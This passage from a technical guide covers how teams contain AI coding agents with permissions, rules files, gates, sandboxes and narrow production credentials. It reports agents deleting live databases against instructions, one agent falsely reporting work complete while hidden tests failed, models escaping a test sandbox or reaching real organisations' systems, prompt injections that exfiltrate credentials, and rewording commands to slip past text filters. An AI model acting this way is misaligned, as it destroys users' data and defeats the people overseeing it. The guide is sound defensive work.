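| Rules file | Nothing | Whether the agent followed the rule | Yes | Small, unless a badly worded rule spoils good work |
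| Harness permission | The tool, command text, file path or web domain | What a permitted program does once it runs | No, but the agent may achieve the same effect with another command | Interruptions and refused commands |
| Approval classifier | The user's messages and the requested action | What the agent has read, and the true state of the target | No, but it depends on a second model's judgement | Occasional false blocks |
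| Operating-system sandbox | Which files and network addresses a program uses | What a permitted action means | No | Little inside it, but each new need takes setting up |
| Credential | Who is asking, and for what kind of action | The reason, and often the details of the change | No | Low if narrow credentials are easy to get, high if each needs a request |
| Target system's interface | The details of each request and who sent it | What the user wanted, and harm done elsewhere | No | None for work that doesn't touch the target |
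| Release process | The finished change and its test results | Anything the agent does outside a release | No | None before the release, then a delay |

Harness permissions usually work by matching text, so rewording a command can get past them. Yang describes a command that first stores the word for "delete" under another name, so a filter looking for that word misses it. AgentTrust, Yang's own tool, undoes such disguises before it checks a command. It gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 test cases, but Yang had patched its rules before that test, so it would probably do worse on new cases.

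An agent can also get round a text filter without disguising anything. The software consultancy Scott Logic points out that a coding agent has to run code it has written, and that this code can read a forbidden folder or contact any address. Anthropic's automatic mode therefore suspends blanket permissions, such as running any Python script, so that these commands also go through the classifier.

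Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot influence it to make a bad decision. It also hides the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot distinguish a job name the agent found in a search from one the agent made up.

A sandbox applies to every program the agent starts inside it, however the agent words the command. But it does not assess what an action means, so it can allow a harmful one. In Yang's example, an agent sends a customer database to an address that the sandbox allows. Default settings can also leave gaps. Scott Logic found that Claude Code's sandboxed shell could read the whole computer and the environment variables, where developers often keep credentials.

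Credentials are more dependable but often crude. Podala Narasimha illustrates this with Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Its ordinary permissions can't let an agent change how many copies of a program are running while forbidding it to set the number to zero, which would shut the program down. A rule at Kubernetes's own interface can block that change because the interface receives the full request. The rule still works if the agent bypasses its usual tools and uses a stolen token, provided the rule covers that token's owner. Podala Narasimha bases this argument on how Kubernetes works and reports no measurements.

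### Instructions and enforcement

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both acted against written instructions. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this in ordinary projects. They collected rules files from public repositories and wrote scripts to check whether agents' code changes followed the rules. Agents followed 54.4% of 2,053 instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

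The evidence for any single instruction is thin, because half of them had three or fewer relevant changes. But when Voria and colleagues looked only at instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still either always or never followed. The scripts are a bigger problem, because only 71% of those in a manually checked sample tested their instruction correctly. Most of the instructions concerned coding style, tests and documentation, and just 18 concerned security, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would ignore a ban on deleting production data. It does show that an agent's following one rule is weak evidence that it will follow another.

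A developer may not notice the difference, because a rules file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026). Changing the agent or the model can also change the behaviour while the file stays the same. *SNARE* (2026) tested 20 combinations of harness and model on harmless tasks and found overeager behaviour in 4.8% to 57.2% of runs, depending on the combination. The worst combination used OpenHands, the harness with the lowest rates in the earlier test by Qu and colleagues. The two sets of rates are not directly comparable, because SNARE adapts its scenarios to provoke each agent, but a team shouldn't assume that a harness which did well in one test will do well with another model.

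Harness permissions can enforce only some written rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared security rules in rules files from 481 public repositories with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control by a strict standard, and up to about 16% did by looser ones. The harness can easily enforce "Never run npm publish", which bans releasing a package to the public, by blocking the command. A rule that allows the command only for a new release is harder to enforce because the harness has no information about whether one is under way. "Never commit secrets" has no matching control because none of the built-in controls checks file contents for secrets.

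Yan's search missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and the study did not count protections outside Claude Code. Teams can also write checks, such as a scanner that looks for passwords in new code. According to Dhuri, a tool called ContextCov, which turns rules files into such checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

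Written instructions can still have strong effects, as Qu and colleagues found when they stated the permitted scope in the prompt. Dhuri also cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which only 4.2% of choices matched a project's current code instead of an outdated rules file. Adding one sentence raised that share to 91.4%. But an instruction that works in one test can fail with another agent or in a longer session, and a team that relies on it for a hard limit may find this out only after a loss.

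### A preregistered test of a rules file and a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, tested a rules file and a gate in the same study. Before the main run in October 2026, Dhuri published the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code in an archive, which released it in November. Fixing both in advance makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards.

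The 278-word rules file covered topics such as money, passwords and dates. Four agents worked on small programs: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri built 20 programs but planned to give some agents only the first 12, and Gemini CLI completed a reduced set because its prepaid credit ran out. The agents worked with the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no rules file. Dhuri had turned off their approval prompts.

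All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations:

- A service refused a request, but an older route that the documentation marked "do not use" would have worked.
- The agent's token did not work, and a more powerful one lay in a nearby file. The documentation also described a destructive administrator's command.
- Material the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address.
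- A file recommended an unknown package for a job that standard tools could do.

In these tests, the rules file included an extra rule about the relevant temptation. For every temptation except the package, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a simulated service. The gate refused any request on a fixed list and recorded the attempt, without using a model.

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode with DeepSeek made all five attempts, sending 11 requests in total, and the gate blocked every request. In one step the agent sent seven requests, including one with an administrator's token from a backup file. When agents had the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused them in 3 of those runs.

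Dhuri planned to run the agents with no file and with the rules file, each with and without the gate. Because of an error, the script ran both conditions only with the gate. The study therefore lacks its most useful comparison and can't show whether the rules file would have prevented crossings at those three boundaries. The package test had no gate, but no agent added the package in either condition, so it showed no difference between them.

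The gate's perfect record also follows from its design, because Dhuri knew the forbidden requests in advance and put them on the list. A team protecting a real system has to work out what belongs on the list, and a gate won't stop a request that the team forgot to include.

A smaller result suggests that the rules file did influence behaviour. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. No such token reached the service when the file was present, although the gate blocked one attempt. Five runs are too few to confirm this.

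The rules file had a clearer effect on ordinary work. Dhuri scored each program with tests that the agents could not see. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of them with no file, 100% with the neutral file, and 67.7% with the rules file. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Codex CLI's fall came from a single rule, which required a unique key with any request that someone might send twice, such as a payment, so that a repeat wouldn't take effect again. The file also told agents to do exactly what the task asked, and to choose the strictest reading if a requirement was unclear. Codex CLI required the key in parts of the programs where the task had not asked for it. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the work complete when its own tests passed but under half of the hidden tests did.

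Dhuri wrote the rules, the tasks and the tests, and the tests favour one reading of an ambiguous rule. The fall came from 6 of 12 programs, each with few tests, so one misreading could fail most of them. Dhuri also scored the agents' messages alone. Each condition at each boundary had 15 runs, but the published plan required 20 for a verdict. No agent produced a confirmed bug of the kinds the study checked for, even without the file, so the study could not have shown that the file reduces such bugs.

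Even so, the Codex CLI result matters to a team that treats rules files as an easy precaution. A line that takes a minute to write can change the agent's work on every later task, and three agents may interpret it as intended while another does not. Dhuri also gave the agents unintended access. The experiment was designed around misplaced credentials, yet its setup left four companies' API keys where every agent could read them, and one run printed them all.

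### How close to the target a hard limit should be

The comparison suggests that hard limits belong close to the thing they protect, so that the agent can work freely up to that point. The incidents at PocketOS, the Supabase project and Replit support this. In the PocketOS incident, Railway's deletion delay covered its dashboard but not its API. A delay in the storage system itself would have covered both, whichever token the agent used. If the agent's account on the Supabase database had lacked permission to drop tables, pasting the wrong address into Prisma would have produced an error. If Replit had blocked changes to the live database during the code freeze, its agent could have kept experimenting on a copy.

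This placement also leaves more room for experiments. Whoever sets a limit near the agent has to predict which early steps will lead to harm. For example, a ban on delete commands in the shell stops the agent from clearing its own test files. If the storage system instead blocks deletion of the production volume, the agent can still clear those files.

The rule works less well for leaks. An agent that can send data anywhere could put it in many places that the company doesn't control. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent tried to share a debugging script through GitHub's public snippet service. The company couldn't set a limit at that service, so it needed one where data leaves its own network or, earlier, where the agent gets access to the data.

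Files on a developer's laptop have no separate interface to protect them. In the case of the 48,218 deleted files, the agent and the live project were on the same computer. The nearest place to set a hard limit there is the operating system, with a sandbox or file permissions that prevent the agent from changing the originals.

Sometimes another company owns the target's interface. Crane couldn't add a delay to Railway's API, but he could have put a small program between the agent and Railway that held the token and passed on only requests about web domains. Podala Narasimha recommends a similar arrangement, in which agents hold no credentials for the servers they manage and have to go through such intermediaries. This arrangement works only if the agent can't find another token.

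A target system also can't determine why an agent took an action. In production, a release the user requested may look identical to one the agent decided on by itself. A person or a classifier with access to the conversation can sometimes tell them apart, so approvals are still needed alongside hard limits.

Late limits can waste work too, since an agent might spend an hour on a change that will be blocked in production. A line in the rules file can warn the agent in advance, and if it ignores the warning, the team loses time but no data. A refusal can also help by giving the agent an alternative. Podala Narasimha's sample rule for Kubernetes blocks an agent from deleting a program and tells it to propose the change for review instead.

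A more accurate rule is to put each hard limit at the last point the team controls that every route to the harm must pass through. For a shared branch, that point is the repository server, which can refuse force-pushes from anyone. For schema changes and personal data, it is the permissions of the agent's database account. The mail service can hold messages until someone approves them, and the cloud account can cap spending. The agent's permission settings belong somewhere its account can't write. Edits to the agent's own branch need no hard limit, because the release process checks them before they reach users.

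## Building a sandbox for free experimentation

An agent in a sandbox can freely take many actions that a team would otherwise gate. In the login example, it could drop the sessions table, install an unfamiliar package or build three alternative login pages, because the tables are copies and the machine holds nothing anyone needs. This works only if the sandbox is actually isolated, and several companies have discovered gaps in their isolation after the fact.

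### How a sandbox confines a command

Suppose the agent asks to run the login tests. Without a sandbox, the harness starts them with the developer's permissions, so they can change or delete anything the developer can. To sandbox the tests, the harness has the operating system start them with fewer permissions. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact another computer or start another program, and the kernel blocks whatever the sandbox forbids.

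File limits usually let the agent read widely but write only to its workspace, the folder that holds the project. This is the default for OpenAI's Codex, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Some files inside the workspace need protection too. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can't change the project's Git folder or its own settings there. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that such files need protection because programs outside the sandbox may later act on their contents.

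Codex blocks network access by default. Claude Code sends traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the proxy also prompts the user about new addresses.

The limits have to cover every program that a command starts. A test run might start a browser and a database, and each of those might start others. As Wiesen describes it, all of them inherit the restrictions on the original command.

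The safest way to handle credentials is to keep them out of the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the agent holds only a limited credential for a proxy. If the agent pushes code, the proxy checks that the push goes to the permitted branch, adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs the software a project needs, then removes them before the agent starts.

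### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both network and file system access. An agent that can contact any address can send out whatever it can read, including a developer's keys. Blocking the network isn't enough on its own, because an agent with free use of the file system could tamper with the controls that keep it offline.

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested an employee by emailing a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude, which sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares an agent's actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch, because the step was part of the request. Hiding the credentials from Claude or blocking the address would have stopped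 the leak.

A team still needs to limit both file access and network access, because each limit has gaps. The agent has to read the project, which may contain a forgotten password, and it usually needs to reach a few outside addresses to download packages.

The same two limits help with honest mistakes and overeagerness. At PocketOS, a sandbox that hid the file with the stray token or blocked Railway's address would have prevented the deletion. Common default settings would not have hidden the file, though, because they restrict writing much more than reading. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but treats network and write limits as mandatory. A team whose laptops hold production tokens has good reason to make the read limits mandatory too.

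### Four kinds of isolation

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies, mainly by whether the agent shares the computer's kernel. An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary programs with fewer permissions. A container gives them their own set of files and a restricted view of the system, but they still use the computer's kernel. gVisor places a substitute kernel between a container and the real one. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down version that starts faster.

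| Kind | Strength | Start-up cost | Upkeep | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Shares the kernel, so much depends on the rules | Lowest | Little at first, then exceptions for new tools | Change the real project and often read most of the computer |
| Container | Shares the kernel, but hides files the team hasn't connected | Moderate | Keeping the container's software current | Anything inside, plus changes to connected folders |
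| gVisor | Stronger than a plain container, probably weaker than a virtual machine | Similar to a container, with slower file access | As for a container, plus fixes for incompatible tools | The same as in a container |
| Virtual machine | Strongest | Highest, with more memory | A whole operating system to maintain | Anything inside, plus whatever the team connects to it |

Start-up time matters most when the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be too much machinery for a command that runs for only 50 milliseconds. It presents an operating-system sandbox for Linux that is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds.

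*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead in a healthcare deployment. Each new network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, which is little compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond. Reading files in sequence took about 20% to 40% longer, which the paper considers unimportant because its agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. The slowdown would matter more for an agent that repeatedly compiles a large program, and gVisor can also cause compatibility problems for build tools, according to *Sandlock*.

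Companies disagree about using virtual machines as sandboxes. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's developer rejected them on Macs because they started too slowly and used too much memory. NVIDIA recommends them and considers the overhead modest compared with the time models take to respond. Both can be right, because Cursor's users may run several agents on one laptop, while a team that uses a single virtual machine for a day's work waits for it to start only once.

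Prasakis, whose own product is a microVM, considers containers weaker than microVMs. He doesn't rank Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, because that depends on what the sandbox has to withstand. For honest mistakes, the kind of kernel matters less than what the team connects to the sandbox, so a virtual machine with a live folder attached is more dangerous than an operating-system sandbox without one.

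A separate kernel matters more if the agent runs code from strangers or is good at finding security flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A developer who supervises an agent on a familiar project can reasonably start with an operating-system sandbox. For unattended work with unfamiliar packages, a virtual machine is worth the extra overhead.

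### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of its three main agent products, depending partly on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own files, which don't persist after it ends. The agent can't access the user's computer, which limits the damage it can do but also prevents it from working on projects stored there. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another.

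Claude Code needs access to the developer's real project and tools, so it uses an operating-system sandbox. Its users can usually read a shell command, so it is reasonable to ask them about exceptions.

Claude Cowork does office work for people who may not understand shell commands, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user selects. The folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting would prevent many accidents, but the agent could still overwrite files. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

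At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside and kept only the code that the agent executes inside the machine. Anthropic says this made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still limits that code. It also moved local connectors outside, partly because some need to reach programs on the user's computer. These connectors now have to be trusted like any other installed software.

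The 84% fall in approval prompts was measured among Anthropic's own staff using the sandbox in Claude Code. Before then, Claude Code asked for approval before most commands and all changes, so there were many prompts to remove. A team that already allows common commands would probably see a smaller fall. The announcement doesn't include the number of sessions or the kinds of tasks involved.

### How Codex and Cursor do it

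Codex follows much the same plan as Claude Code. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes an agent that does routine work inside the boundary without asking for approval, and asks before crossing it. On Macs and Linux, Codex relies on existing tools for those systems.

Windows had no suitable tool for sandboxing Codex, so Wiesen's team built one. Until then, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Windows offers a disposable virtual machine, but home editions don't include it, and Codex needed the developer's actual files and tools.

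Wiesen's first prototype tried to block network access by changing settings that programs normally check. Some programs, including harmless ones, ignore these settings, so the block was unreliable. The current version runs commands under a separate user account, and the Windows firewall blocks that account's outgoing traffic. This requires administrator rights during setup, which the first prototype avoided.

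Cursor's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and Linux kernel features on Linux. On Windows, it runs the Linux version through Windows Subsystem for Linux. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This is Cursor's own figure, and it measures something different from Anthropic's 84%, so the two numbers don't show which sandbox is better.

Cursor also found in testing that a sandbox can waste an agent's time, because agents kept retrying the same blocked commands. The company then changed the harness to show which limit caused each failure and sometimes to suggest asking for more access. Agents recovered better after that, so a clear refusal wastes less time than one that looks like a broken program.

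### Realistic data without live data

An empty database is safe but not much use for testing a login fix. The agent needs accounts with expired passwords, missing names, and addresses in unusual formats.

| Data | How it works | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | A script invents customers and their activity | Everyday experiments | Lacks oddities that nobody thought to invent |
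| Masked copy | The team copies production and replaces personal details | Bugs that depend on real patterns | Masking can miss details, especially in notes and messages |
| Database branch | The database system creates a writable copy that initially shares storage with the original and keeps changes separate | Trying a migration on a large database quickly | Contains everything the original did |
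| Snapshot | The team saves the database at one moment and restores it elsewhere | Repeating an experiment from the same start | Goes out of date and may also hold personal details |

A team could combine these methods by masking the sensitive data in one copy of production, saving that copy as a snapshot and giving each agent its own branch of it. Three agents could then try three versions of the login page at once, and the team could throw away any branch that an agent ruined. The credential that creates branches should stay outside the sandbox, because an agent may also be able to use it to delete the original.

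Even when an agent works in an isolated copy, the model's provider still receives whatever the agent reads, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. A team should therefore use synthetic records unless an experiment needs better data. Anthropic also recommends trying unfamiliar connectors on fake data, because the company running a remote connector can change it after the user approves it.

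A platform that separates development and live databases by default protects people who never read advice on how to do it. Good advice has been easy to find for some time. In August 2025, a Supabase writer called prashant published *The Vibe Coder's Guide to Supabase Environments*, which was meant to prevent "I dropped production" panic attacks. Almost a year later, an agent dropped 22 tables from a Supabase user's live database.

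### Replit's two databases

Replit moved towards such a default after its agent deleted Lemkin's live records. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported in July 2025 that new apps would have separate development and production databases, and that the feature was still in beta.

Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement, in which each app starts with a development database that the agent can change freely. When the user publishes the app, it gets a separate production database. The agent can't change the production data, but it can read it through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

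The same code uses test data in the editor and live data in the published app because it finds its database through a setting, `DATABASE_URL`, that has a different value in each.

Some risk remains because Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to production when the user publishes an update. A column the agent dropped could disappear there too. Replit flags changes that might remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy and waits for approval.

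The replica also lets the agent see customers' data, although the separation protects live data from the agent's changes. Replit suggests checking which database an app uses with a prompt that has the agent display the five newest rows of the app's main table, and those rows may contain real customers' details.

Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps used the same database. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss. Its documentation still explains how to check whether an older app uses one database for both development and production.

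### Results that don't carry over

A change can work in the sandbox and fail in production if the sandbox data is a poor copy of the real data. Suppose the agent tries to prevent duplicate accounts by requiring every email address to be unique. The sandbox has fifty invented customers with different addresses, so the change succeeds. In production, 300 customers have signed up twice, so the change fails. Replit warns about this kind of failure, as well as about adding a required field to a table that already has rows and changing a column's type when existing values don't fit.

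Speed is just as hard to judge from a small copy. A badly written query takes no noticeable time on 50 rows but might take minutes on ten million. A migration that finishes instantly in the sandbox could keep customers from logging in while it runs in production. A single agent's tests also don't show what happens when 1,000 people log in at once.

Even with good data, a sandbox can give misleading results if its software differs from production. Replit's publishing step copies tables and columns but not triggers, which are actions a database runs automatically when data changes. A login fix that relies on a trigger would work in development and do nothing in production. Replit's development and production databases also handle encrypted connections differently, so connection code that works with one can fail with the other. Fake versions of outside services cause similar problems if they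 accept every payment or deliver every email.

Testing on more realistic copies reveals more of these problems but usually exposes more personal data to the agent. A team can avoid much of this tradeoff by testing in two steps. The agent experiments on synthetic records, and an automatic job then tests its finished change on a full copy that the agent can't read. The job reports to the agent whether the change passed and describes any error without customers' details.

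### When a sandbox isn't one

An environment called a sandbox can still be connected to something valuable, often through shared storage. The 614 junctions in the test copy led to live files, and Replit's single database meant that every experiment ran on live data. Even a well-built sandbox usually gives the agent a writable project folder, so the agent can still ruin that project. To prevent this, the agent can work on a separate copy while the original stays on a server it can't write to.

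The boundary may also cover fewer tools than its users expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, while local connectors run with the user's full access. The agent's web tool may therefore still open an address that a team has blocked in the sandbox. If one boundary has to cover everything, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

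An experiment run with real credentials can affect live systems. A container often inherits the developer's environment variables, including keys that the task doesn't need. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own limits inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials. NVIDIA recommends starting with no credentials or very few, then adding only those the current task requires. Sandbox credentials should work only on test systems.

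Allowing an address can permit functions the team didn't intend to allow. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's service to reach the model, so the sandbox allowed that address. The service also accepts file uploads. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload the user's files to someone else's account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the address, not the account.

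Anthropic now assumes that an agent allowed to reach an address can use every function available there. It changed its proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. Code repositories and package registries pose the same risk, because a program may be able to publish to them as well as download from them. A read-only mirror of the registry lets the agent install packages without giving it a place to send data.

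An unintended live connection is especially dangerous because nobody is watching for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task in the tests was to break into fictional targets, and the prompt said it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

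The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic found them in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse. Claude had reason to think that everything it found was part of the exercise, and it often treated real systems that way. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but it is judging its own product, and one model kept going after it recognised that it had probably reached a real system.

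Coding agents aren't normally told to attack anything, but they can be misled in a similar way. An agent wrongly told that a database is disposable has little reason to avoid emptying it. The team should check that the sandbox is isolated before telling the agent that its actions can't do harm. Anthropic concluded that testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

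### What a sandbox costs

Configuration is often the most work in running a sandbox. Haugland notes that many commands need unexpected permissions, even for basic tests. *Sandbox troubleshooting*, from the open-source project Apache Magpie, contains a growing list of tools that an overly strict sandbox breaks. The errors often look unrelated to the sandbox, such as a network address already being in use or a failure to connect to Docker, a common tool for running containers. A developer might spend an hour on the wrong problem before suspecting the sandbox.

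Each fix widens the sandbox a little. Apache Magpie asks for a one-line reason with each exception, which makes it easier to remove exceptions that are no longer needed. Without such a record, a sandbox can become almost open within a year while everyone still thinks it is closed.

Setup can also discourage people from using a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. Complaints included difficult setup and awkward file sharing. He found respondents through his own contacts, a startup community and his university, and treats the result as anecdotal. Haugland similarly reports that about a third of requests used Cursor's sandbox on the systems where it is available. A team will use a sandbox more if somebody has already installed the project's usual tools in it.

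Sandboxes also need to be replaced regularly. NVIDIA warns that old ones accumulate credentials, private code and programs from earlier tasks. It suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding long-lived ones on a schedule, such as weekly.

Strong isolation can hide the agent's activity from the people responsible for security. Companies often run monitoring software on employees' computers, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring. A team can recover some visibility by logging traffic at the proxy, outside the agent's control. The team needs to know quickly if the agent contacts anything outside its disposable environment, but doesn't need to examine every command run inside it.

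### Checklist before opening a sandbox

Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. Tests provide better evidence, and Codex includes a command for running a program under its sandbox to see what happens. A successful start is weak evidence that the team's limits are in place, because Anthropic's separate sandbox program, for example, starts with default limits if it can't find the team's settings file.

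Someone other than the person who built the sandbox should run these checks, using harmless test files and addresses the team controls:

1. **Tools.** List every way the agent can act, including file tools, web tools and connectors. Confirm that each one is inside the boundary or has its own limit.
2. **Files.** Use each tool to try to create a test file outside the workspace. Every attempt should fail. Check that the agent can't read folders containing keys or change its own settings.
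3. **Network.** Try to contact an address that isn't on the approved list, from the shell, from a script and from the web tool. Every attempt should fail.
4. **Allowed addresses.** Write down what the agent could send, publish or change at each approved address. Remove the address or restrict its functions if the answer is more than the experiments need.
5. **Credentials.** Look for keys in files, environment variables and saved logins. Have the owner of each one confirm that it works only on test systems.
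6. **Storage.** Add a labelled test record to production through the normal app and confirm that it doesn't appear in the sandbox's database. Check where every connected folder and link really leads.
7. **Data.** Search the test database for real names, email addresses and phone numbers, including in notes and messages.
8. **Monitoring.** Ask whoever watches the logs to find the failed attempts from the earlier checks. If they can't, they probably won't notice a real one.
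9. **Ordinary work.** Install the project's packages, build it and run its tests. Fix any false blocks now, and record the reason for each exception.
10. **Destruction.** Once the other checks have passed, delete everything the agent can delete. Confirm that production and colleagues' work are unchanged, then rebuild the sandbox and time it. If anyone objects to this check, find out what they are afraid of losing and move it elsewhere.

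Repeat the relevant checks whenever someone adds a tool, folder, credential or address, and after updates to the harness.

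## Giving an agent access to production

Some work requires access to the live system. If customers can't log in but the same code works in staging, an agent in a sandbox can't examine the problem. The cause may be a full disk, an expired certificate or a record that exists only in production. The agent needs some access to production to find it, but rarely as much as a developer's login would give.

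### The least access for three jobs

| Job | Access that is usually enough | What the agent doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Read real logs | A search of one service's logs for the hours that matter | A login to the servers or the database |
| Diagnose a live fault | Logs and performance measurements, plus read-only queries on a replica | Any way to restart, change or delete something |
| Run a migration | A way to ask another program to run one reviewed migration | A direct connection to the production database |

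Access to logs is the easiest to limit, because the agent can search them without touching the system that produced them. But a login service's logs may contain customers' email addresses, and anyone on the internet can add text to them by typing a made-up username. The team should mask personal details and make sure an agent reading these logs can't send data outside.

Diagnosis often requires looking at data too. An agent may see in the logs that some logins fail, then query the database and find that all the affected customers signed up before a certain date. It needs only read access to do this, and it can then write the fix in the sandbox.

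Migrations are harder to limit. In PostgreSQL, an account that can change a table's structure can also drop the table, and ordinary permissions can't separate the two. The team can instead withhold that account's credential from the agent and let another program use it.

### Credentials for production

Each environment should have its own credential that fails everywhere else. On Railway, an account token can do whatever its owner can, so a founder's token is among the most dangerous to leave on a laptop. A separate account for the agent, with a junior role, creates tokens that can do less. Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026) announced access groups, which let some enterprise customers limit the projects each member can see. Workspace administrators still see every project, so access groups don't restrict a token that an administrator creates.

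A read-only role is a database account that can read data but not change it. A read-only replica also keeps the agent's slow queries off the live database. Hosting companies don't always offer an equivalent for their own services. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token for production, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none. The responder suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but written rules had already failed at PocketOS.

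Railway offers viewer-level access to apps that connect through OAuth, a sign-in method in which the user approves each app in a browser. The user also picks which projects to share. Railway's *Scopes and User Consent* explains that the level an app requests is only a maximum, so an app that asks for administrator access gets member access if the user is a member.

Supabase's connector for agents can be set to read-only and limited to one project. Tinycore Studios' *Supabase MCP shows the real permission problem for agentic tools* (2026) compares a connector restricted in both ways to a database inspector, and an account-wide connector to a "delegated operations console".

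Read-only access can still leak data. Supabase describes an attack in which General Analysis hid instructions in a database field for a developer's agent to read. The instructions directed the agent to copy private data into another field that the attacker could see. A read-only connector can't write the data back, but Willison (2025) still considered the risk enormous because the agent may have another tool that can send data out.

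Short-lived tokens limit the time in which a mistake can happen. Railway issues OAuth access tokens that expire after an hour. This protects against a token that someone has forgotten, but not against mistakes made while the token still works. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A program may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens. Revoking an app's access on Railway disables its refresh token at once, but existing access tokens can last up to another hour. Deleting an ordinary API token takes effect immediately.

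Where the credential is stored also matters. Railway says its connector puts no long-lived credential in the editor's settings. But by default the connector uses the login that Railway's command-line program has saved on the same computer, and an agent with a shell may be able to run that program directly. The connector needs a user's identity for billing and audit records, so it doesn't accept project tokens.

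Abdelwahab writes that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". But Railway's own documentation lists several of those tools as destructive and advises limiting the connector to non-critical environments where possible.

### A proxy that holds the real token

A proxy can enforce narrower limits than the token it holds. In the cloud version of Claude Code, for example, the proxy adds the real GitHub token to a push only after it verifies the sandbox's limited credential and checks which repository and branch the push would change.

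The proxy adds the GitHub token only after checking the branch, so a push to the wrong branch is rejected before it has a valid token. An attacker who stole the sandbox's credential couldn't use it to sign in to GitHub, because only the proxy recognises it. GitHub tokens usually grant write access to a whole repository, so the proxy has to restrict the agent to one branch itself.

Anthropic designed the proxy to protect credentials and destinations. It doesn't check code quality, so a faulty login fix on the permitted branch gets through, and the release process has to catch it.

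Somebody has to write such checks for each service. This is fairly easy for Git because each push names its branch, but harder for a database, where the proxy has to work out what a query would do. Bytebase's *How to prevent AI agent from dropping your production database* describes a commercial proxy that does this. The agent signs in under its own identity and never sees the database's address or password. The proxy rejects destructive changes to the database's structure and updates that don't limit which rows they affect. It also logs who ran each command and on whose behalf.

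### Why an agent's needs are hard to list in advance

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. A developer can work out what access a fixed program needs by reading its code. If a nightly report reads two tables, its account needs read access to those two tables, and that stays true until someone changes the program.

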